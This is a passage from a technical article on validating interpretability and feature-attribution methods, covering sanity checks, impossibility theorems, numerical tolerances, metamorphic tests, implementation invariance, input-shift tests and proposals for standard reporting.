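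They also compared the metrics on neurons with a known concept, mostly from the last layer of a classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. Correlation was best at telling correct descriptions from wrong ones, scoring 0.88 where 1 is perfect, while recall scored 0.67. Precision, which fails the missing labels test, scored 0.80, close to the 0.81 of F1 and IoU. So a metric can fail a sanity check without doing badly in practice. Precision may have scored well here because the wrong descriptions were rarely just too narrow.

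In an earlier study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined metrics that alter an image's pixels and measure how the classifier's confidence changes. Since nobody knows the true saliency map, they tested whether the metrics were consistent. They compared four attribution methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small images and one network.

The metrics ranked the methods differently from image to image. The best agreement was 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and researchers often regard values under 0.65 as unreliable. The rankings also depended on the order of deletion. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels first, gradient times input or SHAP ranked highest, depending on what replaced the pixels. When they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, the edge detector was among the best. The edge detector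 doesn't use the network, so any metric that ranks it so highly has failed a null check.

Consistency is a weak requirement, since a metric that ranked methods alphabetically would be perfectly consistent. Tomsett and colleagues note that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be valid. They also warn that their figures come from a single network.

### Methods designed to pass

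Once a check is well known, developers can design a method to pass it. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* does this for the randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues by comparing the labels' gradient-times-input scores at each pixel. The method keeps a label's positive score for a pixel only if no other label scores that pixel higher, and a negative score only if no other label scores it lower.

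Suppose three pixels score (3, 2, −1) for "cat" and (1, 2.5, −1.5) for "dog". The map for "cat" becomes (3, 0, 0). In a random network with $k$ labels, each label is equally likely to win a pixel, so a fraction $1 - 1/k$ of the map becomes blank, or 99.9% with ImageNet's 1,000 labels. A trained network's map keeps more, because the winning label's gradient is more closely aligned with the image. The two maps look very different, so the method passes.

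The pass is weak evidence because the competition would blank out a random network's map even if the underlying scores were poor. In an extreme case, a program could take a Guided BackProp map and shuffle its pixels in an order calculated from the network's weights. The resulting map would be useless, but it would change completely whenever the weights changed.

Competition between labels is more sensible than that, since it removes outlines that every label shares, which is the defect the tests had exposed. But the original scores for "cat" add up to 4 and the new ones add up to 3, so the method no longer satisfies completeness exactly, and the randomization tests alone would not detect this.

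The remedy is to judge a method by checks or models that were not used to design it, as Gwardys did. Such a test can be used only once. Gwardys fixed the false alarms found on the 191 new models, so an unbiased measurement of the repaired version would need another set of models.

### Impossibility results

A method that passes every exact check may still be unable to answer a user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would have in its own function.

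Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature slightly will raise the output. Consider two models with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0:

$$f(x) = \tfrac{x}{2}, \qquad g(x) = \min\!\left(1.5x,\; 2 - \tfrac{x}{2}\right)$$

Both $f$ and $g$ are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both. But raising the input to 2.2 raises $f$ to 1.1 and lowers $g$ to 0.9. Any rule that uses only the attribution to predict the direction of change must predict "rising" with the same probability $q$ for both functions. It is then right about $f$ with probability $q$ and about $g$ with probability $1 - q$, so its average accuracy is 1/2, the same as a coin toss. Linearity extends the example to models with many features.

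The theorem covers any two behaviours near the input:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the worst-case probability of recognising the first behaviour when it is present, and sensitivity is the same probability for the second behaviour. The proof assumes that the baseline can lie outside the neighbourhood and that the models are flexible enough to bend between the baseline and the neighbourhood, as neural networks are. The theorem does not apply to linear models, because a straight line through the two points must have a slope of 1/2. It also does not apply to the plain gradient, which is 0.5 for $f$ and −0.5 for $g$ and so gives the correct answer for small enough changes.

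Sarpong and Commey summarize the result as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem is narrower than that, since integrated gradients meets both of the theorem's requirements. The difficulty is in what a user can infer from the attribution scores.

The theorem describes the worst case, and the methods may do better on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of polynomials with random coefficients, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained networks on real data and used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. The gradient and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data,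 but no method did on images.

Their alternative is to test the model directly. To find out whether a higher income would improve a loan applicant's score, one can raise the income in the input and run the model again. This takes more runs if there are many features or possible changes, but it doesn't depend on a baseline.

These results limit validation but not verification. Correct code for integrated gradients returns 1 for both $f$ and $g$, and it should pass every exact check on them. Adding more such checks can't help a user tell $f$ from $g$.

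*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a theorem, with a machine-checked proof, that affects which answers a test should require. It concerns rankings of strongly correlated features, such as two measurements of the same income. When two equally accurate models rely on different features, a faithful ranking has to put a different feature first for each model, while a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two features tied, which averaging the attributions over many models achieves. A tester who required the same strict ranking after every retraining would therefore fail a method for correctly reporting that the models differ.

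## Putting the checks together in a test suite

A study usually needs several kinds of check, and running the quickest ones first saves time and makes later results easier to interpret. For example, if a hook never runs, patching has no effect on either a trained network or a random one, so comparing the two is uninformative.

### The order of the checks

The suite starts with exact checks on a tiny model with random weights. Two layers are enough, and a laptop can run the checks in 64-bit precision within seconds. Every dimension should have a different size, such as 2 prompts, 5 tokens, 12 vector entries and 23 vocabulary items, so that code that mixes up prompts and positions will usually crash instead of returning plausible numbers. The gains and biases should also be random, because their usual starting values of 1 and 0 would hide the double-normalization bug and any code that omits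 a bias.

The tester then repeats the exact checks on the real model, using the study's number format and library versions. This can expose problems that the tiny model doesn't have, such as Gemma-2's squeezed scores or a library that returns the last vector already normalized. The checks should run again after every library update. They take little time. In JLence, validation takes seconds, while computing the full Jacobian of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma takes about 20 minutes.

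The next checks compare the finding itself with a null that fits the claim, such as a second fine-tuning run for a claim about fine-tuning. The tester should choose the null and the threshold before seeing the result, because it is easy to find some null that a result beats.

The planted case comes last because it takes the most work to build. The suite still needs it, since a method that never reported anything would pass every null check. If a circuit search misses a mechanism the tester planted, its failure to find one in the real model is weak evidence that none exists.

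The table gives one inexpensive check for each family of methods.

| Method | Case | Required answer | Fault it exposes | Fault it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens | last layer, two prompts at once | the model's own scores | normalizing twice, reading the wrong position | wrong layer or matrix earlier in the network | one run |
| Attribution with completeness | any input and baseline | scores add up to the difference in output | lost feature, wrong baseline | scores assigned to the wrong features | two runs beyond the attribution itself |
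| Probe | labels set by coin toss | about 50% accuracy on test examples | test examples in the training data | labels that a probe can learn from the words alone | training one probe |
| SAE | reconstruction plus error term, no feature changed | unchanged output | reading and writing at different places | a useless SAE | two runs |
| Patching | all positions at one layer | the other run's output | hook that never runs, missed positions | wrong layer | three runs |
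| Circuit | everything outside an empty circuit resampled | the output on the replacement prompt | components the ablation code doesn't reach | wrong connections in the real circuit | three runs |

The probe's required answer holds only up to sampling error. With 1,000 test examples, correct code will usually score between 47% and 53%.

### Setting a tolerance

The tolerance depends first on the number format. The gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size:

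| Format | Gap near 1 | Gap near 100 | Gap near 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.0000000000000002 | 0.00000000000001 | 0.000000000002 |
| 32-bit | 0.0000001 | 0.000008 | 0.001 |
| 16-bit (float16) | 0.001 | 0.06 | 8 |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 0.008 | 0.5 | 64 |

A common mistake is to base the tolerance on the size of the final answer. When large positive and negative numbers cancel, the rounding error depends on the large numbers. Adding $n$ numbers $t_i$ one after another can produce an error of up to about

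$$(n-1)\,u\sum_i |t_i|$$

where $u$ is half the gap just above 1. Suppose direct logit attribution splits a score of 16 into 97 terms whose absolute values add up to 10,000. In 32-bit numbers, the worst-case error is about 0.06. The actual error will normally be far smaller, but a tolerance of one millionth of the score, 0.000016, could easily fail correct code.

Repeating the comparison in 64-bit instead of 32-bit precision gives a better answer than the formula, because it makes rounding errors roughly 500 million times smaller. A large model may not fit in memory at 64 bits, but a tester can still run a single layer or the tiny model that way. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma, for example, takes up about 34 GB in 32-bit numbers, so a 64-bit copy wouldn't fit on the 64 GB computer that JLence used.

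Planted bugs help set the upper limit on the tolerance. If correct code deviates by at most 0.00002 and the mildest planted bug causes a deviation of 0.003, a tolerance of 0.0002 separates them. If the two ranges overlap, no tolerance will work, and the tester needs a different case or more precision.

A near match can hide an error, especially when the tester measures it by cosine similarity. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.9999 because they share a large first entry. Without that entry, the similarity is 0. Residual-stream vectors often share large components, so the error from reading the wrong position can look like rounding error. The largest absolute difference between entries, which is 1 in this example, makes the error easier to notice.

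candle-mi, the Rust library mentioned earlier, provides a less clear-cut case. Its developers compared its SAE features for "The capital of France is" with those from a Python script. Both programs found 14 active features out of 16,384, and the strength of the top feature differed by only 0.003 out of 44. Nine of the ten strongest features matched, but the tenth was feature 6320 in Rust and feature 688 in Python. If these two features are almost equally strong, a tiny difference could swap them.

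The activation vector had a length of 61.7991 in Rust and 61.8125 in Python. That difference is about 3,500 times the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers of this size. One program may have used a less precise format for part of the calculation, or the two may calculate something differently. Running both in 64 bits would help distinguish these explanations.

### Comparing two runs

Even when nobody knows the correct output for one run, a tester can sometimes check whether the outputs of two runs are related as they should be. Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. For example, doubling a model's output must double its integrated gradients, and explaining an input alone or in a batch with others must give the same result, up to rounding. Such a check can't detect a fault that affects both runs in the same way, and code that always returns zeros passes both examples.

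Spieker and colleagues applied the idea to SHAP and LIME, using models of nearly equal accuracy. One of their relations requires that if two models share a most important feature, changing it moves both predictions in the same direction. SHAP and LIME violated this in 1% to 2% of applicable cases on house prices and 14% on wine ratings. Another relation requires the effects of changing the top two features to be roughly proportional to their importance scores. Its violation rates ranged from 33% to 70%.

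These violations don't necessarily indicate a fault, as Spieker and colleagues acknowledge. A relation is an exact check only if it follows from the method's definition. For example, the correct Shapley values for $\min(x_1, 1) + x_2/4$ at (3, 2) with a zero baseline are 1 and 0.5, but raising $x_1$ by 0.1 doesn't change the output, while raising $x_2$ by 0.1 adds 0.025. The feature with the smaller Shapley value has the larger effect because Shapley values cover the whole change from the baseline, while the test covers only a small step.

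### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give equivalent networks the same scores. Gradients satisfy it because the chain rule gives the same total derivative no matter how a calculation is divided into steps. LRP and DeepLIFT replace gradients with differences between values, and the chain rule does not generally hold for such differences.

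*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product of 2, 3 and 4. One network multiplies 2 and 3 first, and the other multiplies 3 and 4 first. Both return 24. The paper examines an LRP rule that divides the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. In the first network, 4 receives 12, and the other 12 is split equally between 2 and 3, which receive 6 each.

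| Method | $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | $x_1(x_2x_3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP with equal shares | 6, 6, 12 | 12, 6, 6 |
| Setting one input to zero | 24, 24, 24 | 24, 24, 24 |
| Gradient times input | 24, 24, 24 | 24, 24, 24 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8 |

Both sets of LRP scores add up to 24, so a completeness check would not reveal the difference.

Linear attention, a variant of attention without the softmax, multiplies three matrices, and one order of multiplication can be much faster on long texts. You et al. trained small linear-attention models on handwritten digits and found that the LRP scores depended on the order, so a programmer could change the explanations just by speeding up the code. Ordinary attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this particular regrouping. You et al. suspect that the axiom can also fail in ordinary attention,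 but they demonstrate a violation only without the softmax.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) constructs a functionally equivalent version of the image classifier VGG19 on which LRP's $z^+$ rule gives nearly all attribution to image regions that can't affect the output. The modified network adds contributions that cancel. Suppose the relevant region contributes 1 to a unit, and two new units add +9 and −9 from an irrelevant region. The total is still 1, but the $z^+$ rule counts only positive contributions, so the irrelevant region gets nine tenths of the relevance.

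The axiom suits methods that explain which function a network computes, but not circuit analysis, which is meant to describe how the network computes it. A circuit that starts by multiplying the first two numbers is correct for one of You et al.'s networks and wrong for the other.

To check the code, a tester can make a change that should not affect even LRP, such as reordering a hidden layer's units along with their weights. If the map changes by more than rounding error, the code has a bug.

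### Shifting every input by a constant

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested a change to the input that the network cancels out. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), then made a copy for images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. If $w$ contains a first-layer unit's weights and $m$ is the shift, the copy's bias must be

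$$b_2 = b_1 - w \cdot m$$

Suppose a unit has weights (2, 1) and a bias of 0.5, and the input is (1, 0). Its value is 2.5. After the shift, the input is (0, −1) and the bias is 3.5, so the value is again 2.5. The change in bias cancels the shift for every image, so the two networks have the same outputs and gradients.

| Method | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |
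| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

In the experiments, shifting the input images did not change the maps from the gradient, Guided BackProp or PatternNet, but it did change those from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. With a black baseline, the maps from integrated gradients also stayed the same, because black became −1 in the shifted images and the baseline moved with it.

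A shift that varies across the image can make a chosen picture appear in the map. If a pixel has a value of 0.1 and a gradient of 2, adding 0.15 to the pixel raises its gradient-times-input score from 0.2 to 0.5. Kindermans and colleagues used such a shift to make a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit. The cat also appeared with LRP and with integrated gradients using either baseline. It did not appear with PatternAttribution, which relies on covariances that stay the same when every image is shifted in the same way.

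Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, objects that the comparison is unfair because the black baseline shifts with the images while the baseline of zeros stays fixed. When Tan shifted the zeros by the same amount, the map stayed the same. The objection is reasonable, because zero is the value of a white pixel in the shifted images. The method therefore compares the digit with a black image in one network and a white image in the other, and there is no reason to expect the two maps to match.

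If $F_2(z + m) = F_1(z)$ for every image $z$, shifting both the input and the baseline by the constant $m$ must leave the integrated gradients map unchanged, because the difference between input and baseline and the gradients along the path stay the same. Tan nevertheless reports that a cross-shaped shift changed the map even with a shifted baseline. The formula rules this out, so either the baseline or the network probably didn't compensate for the shift pixel by pixel.

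The test is therefore an exact check on code, as long as the tester states what happens to the baseline. Gradient times input must change by exactly the gradient times $m$, which is (−2, −1) in the example. The test does not show whether this change counts against the method. Kindermans and colleagues point out that a person would notice a cat in the map of a digit, but it is unclear how anyone would notice a similar distortion in a model for sound or text.

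### What existing tools check

Some libraries run checks automatically. SHAP, for example, runs its sum check for tree models. Dumas's nnterp runs four tests when it loads a model: layer outputs must have the expected shape, attention probabilities must add up to 1, interventions must change the output, and skipping layers must not break the order of cause and effect. The intervention test catches a hook that never runs. But attention probabilities still add up to 1 if the code reads the wrong head, and an intervention at the wrong layer still changes the output. Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks without a formal guarantee. Users can also run nnterp's full test suite on their own models.

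Dumas contrasts nnterp with TransformerLens, a popular library that rewrites each model's code so that all models share an interface. Rewriting can introduce small numerical differences, so the obvious exact check is to compare every score from the rewritten model with the original's.

Other tools offer checks that users must choose to run. *Quantus* (2022) describes a library with more than 30 measures for evaluating explanations. Its *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* lists two randomization tests, one that randomizes the weights and one that compares the maps for two classes. A catalogue of measures by DFKI, a German research centre for AI, lists the constant input shift as applicable to any kind of explanation for which one can measure similarity.

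*Benchmarking eXplainable AI* (Le, Nauta and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 17 toolkits with 86 measures. Only Quantus offered weight randomization, and only one other toolkit tested implementation invariance. There seems to be no similar count of how many papers report such checks.

Le and colleagues also ran four implementations of the infidelity measure on the same integrated-gradients map, using default settings. The original code returned 1.21, InterpretDL 2.36, Captum 5,735 and Quantus 24,780. Le and colleagues attribute the differences to how each implementation alters the image by default. All four ranked the three attribution methods in the same order.

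A linear model could test that explanation. Infidelity compares the change in output that an attribution predicts with the actual change. If the attribution is a linear model's gradient, the two are equal however the input is altered, so all four implementations should return 0.

Bug reports for explanation libraries can be mistaken. In 2025, Xuanxiang Huang and colleagues reported many errors in PyXAI, which explains tree models by finding conditions that guarantee a prediction. In *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*, PyXAI's developers confirm one bug, in how the library handled random forests whose trees were evenly split between yes and no. They say such ties are uncommon in practice, so tests on ordinary data might rarely include one, but a forest of two trees that disagree would always produce one.

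The developers attribute the other discrepancies to different definitions. In their example, a model outputs yes for anyone over 5 who is either at most 30 or unvaccinated. For an unvaccinated 25-year-old, PyXAI returns two explanations, "over 5 and at most 30" and "over 5 and unvaccinated". Under the critics' definition, the only minimal explanation is "aged 25", so PyXAI's second explanation counts as an error. A tester has to establish which definition the code is meant to follow before calling this a bug.

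AI now writes a lot of research code, often faster than people can read it. This makes degenerate cases more valuable, because a tester can run them without reading the code. The tester should still work out the required answers independently, because an AI model that writes both the code and the tests can build the same misreading of the definition into both.

### Proposals for standard reporting

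Recent proposals differ on what researchers should report. Sarpong and Commey want studies to state the assumptions behind an attribution. Their ten-item checklist rests on five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input the method uses, which path it follows, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity a backward pass conserves. Stating these choices would prevent some false alarms when two libraries disagree.

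Korznikov and colleagues propose three partly random versions of an SAE as a baseline. Each SAE in their study took about 12 hours to train on one high-end graphics processor, so training all three versions for every new SAE would add about 36 hours per setting, or 180 hours for the five sparsity levels they tested.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the broadest proposal, which is that researchers should state which behaviour and inputs they are explaining, how much error the best explanation leaves, whether other explanations fit equally well, how uncertain the result is, and which random or altered networks they compared it with. The paper argues that this need not take much computation, since shuffling labels or rotating activations doesn't require retraining the model.

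Computing time is still a reasonable objection to making all these checks compulsory. The 20 random versions needed for a p-value below 0.05 are quick to run for a probe, but they take 240 hours of training for a method that needs 12 hours each time. Even *The Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

Requiring checks can also lead researchers to treat them as a formality. Researchers who must report a null can choose one that is easy to beat, as the shuffled values in the physics study were. Those who must report an exact check can run a self-patch, which passes even if the hook never runs. *The Dead Salmons* concedes that its framework does not stop researchers from choosing a task that favours a particular explanation. The framework only requires them to disclose the choice.

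Finally, a pass can give false reassurance. Binder and colleagues complain that people overestimate randomization tests and use them as the only criterion for accepting or rejecting a method. A compulsory test could strengthen that habit.

These objections are stronger against null checks and planted cases than against exact checks, which usually take a few runs of the model. Journals and conferences could reasonably expect authors to publish the exact checks with their code, including the tolerance and the largest deviation. For null checks, requiring authors to justify their choice of null makes more sense than prescribing the same null for every study. Authors should also name a fault that each check would miss, since this would make it harder to present a self-patch as proof that the patching code works.
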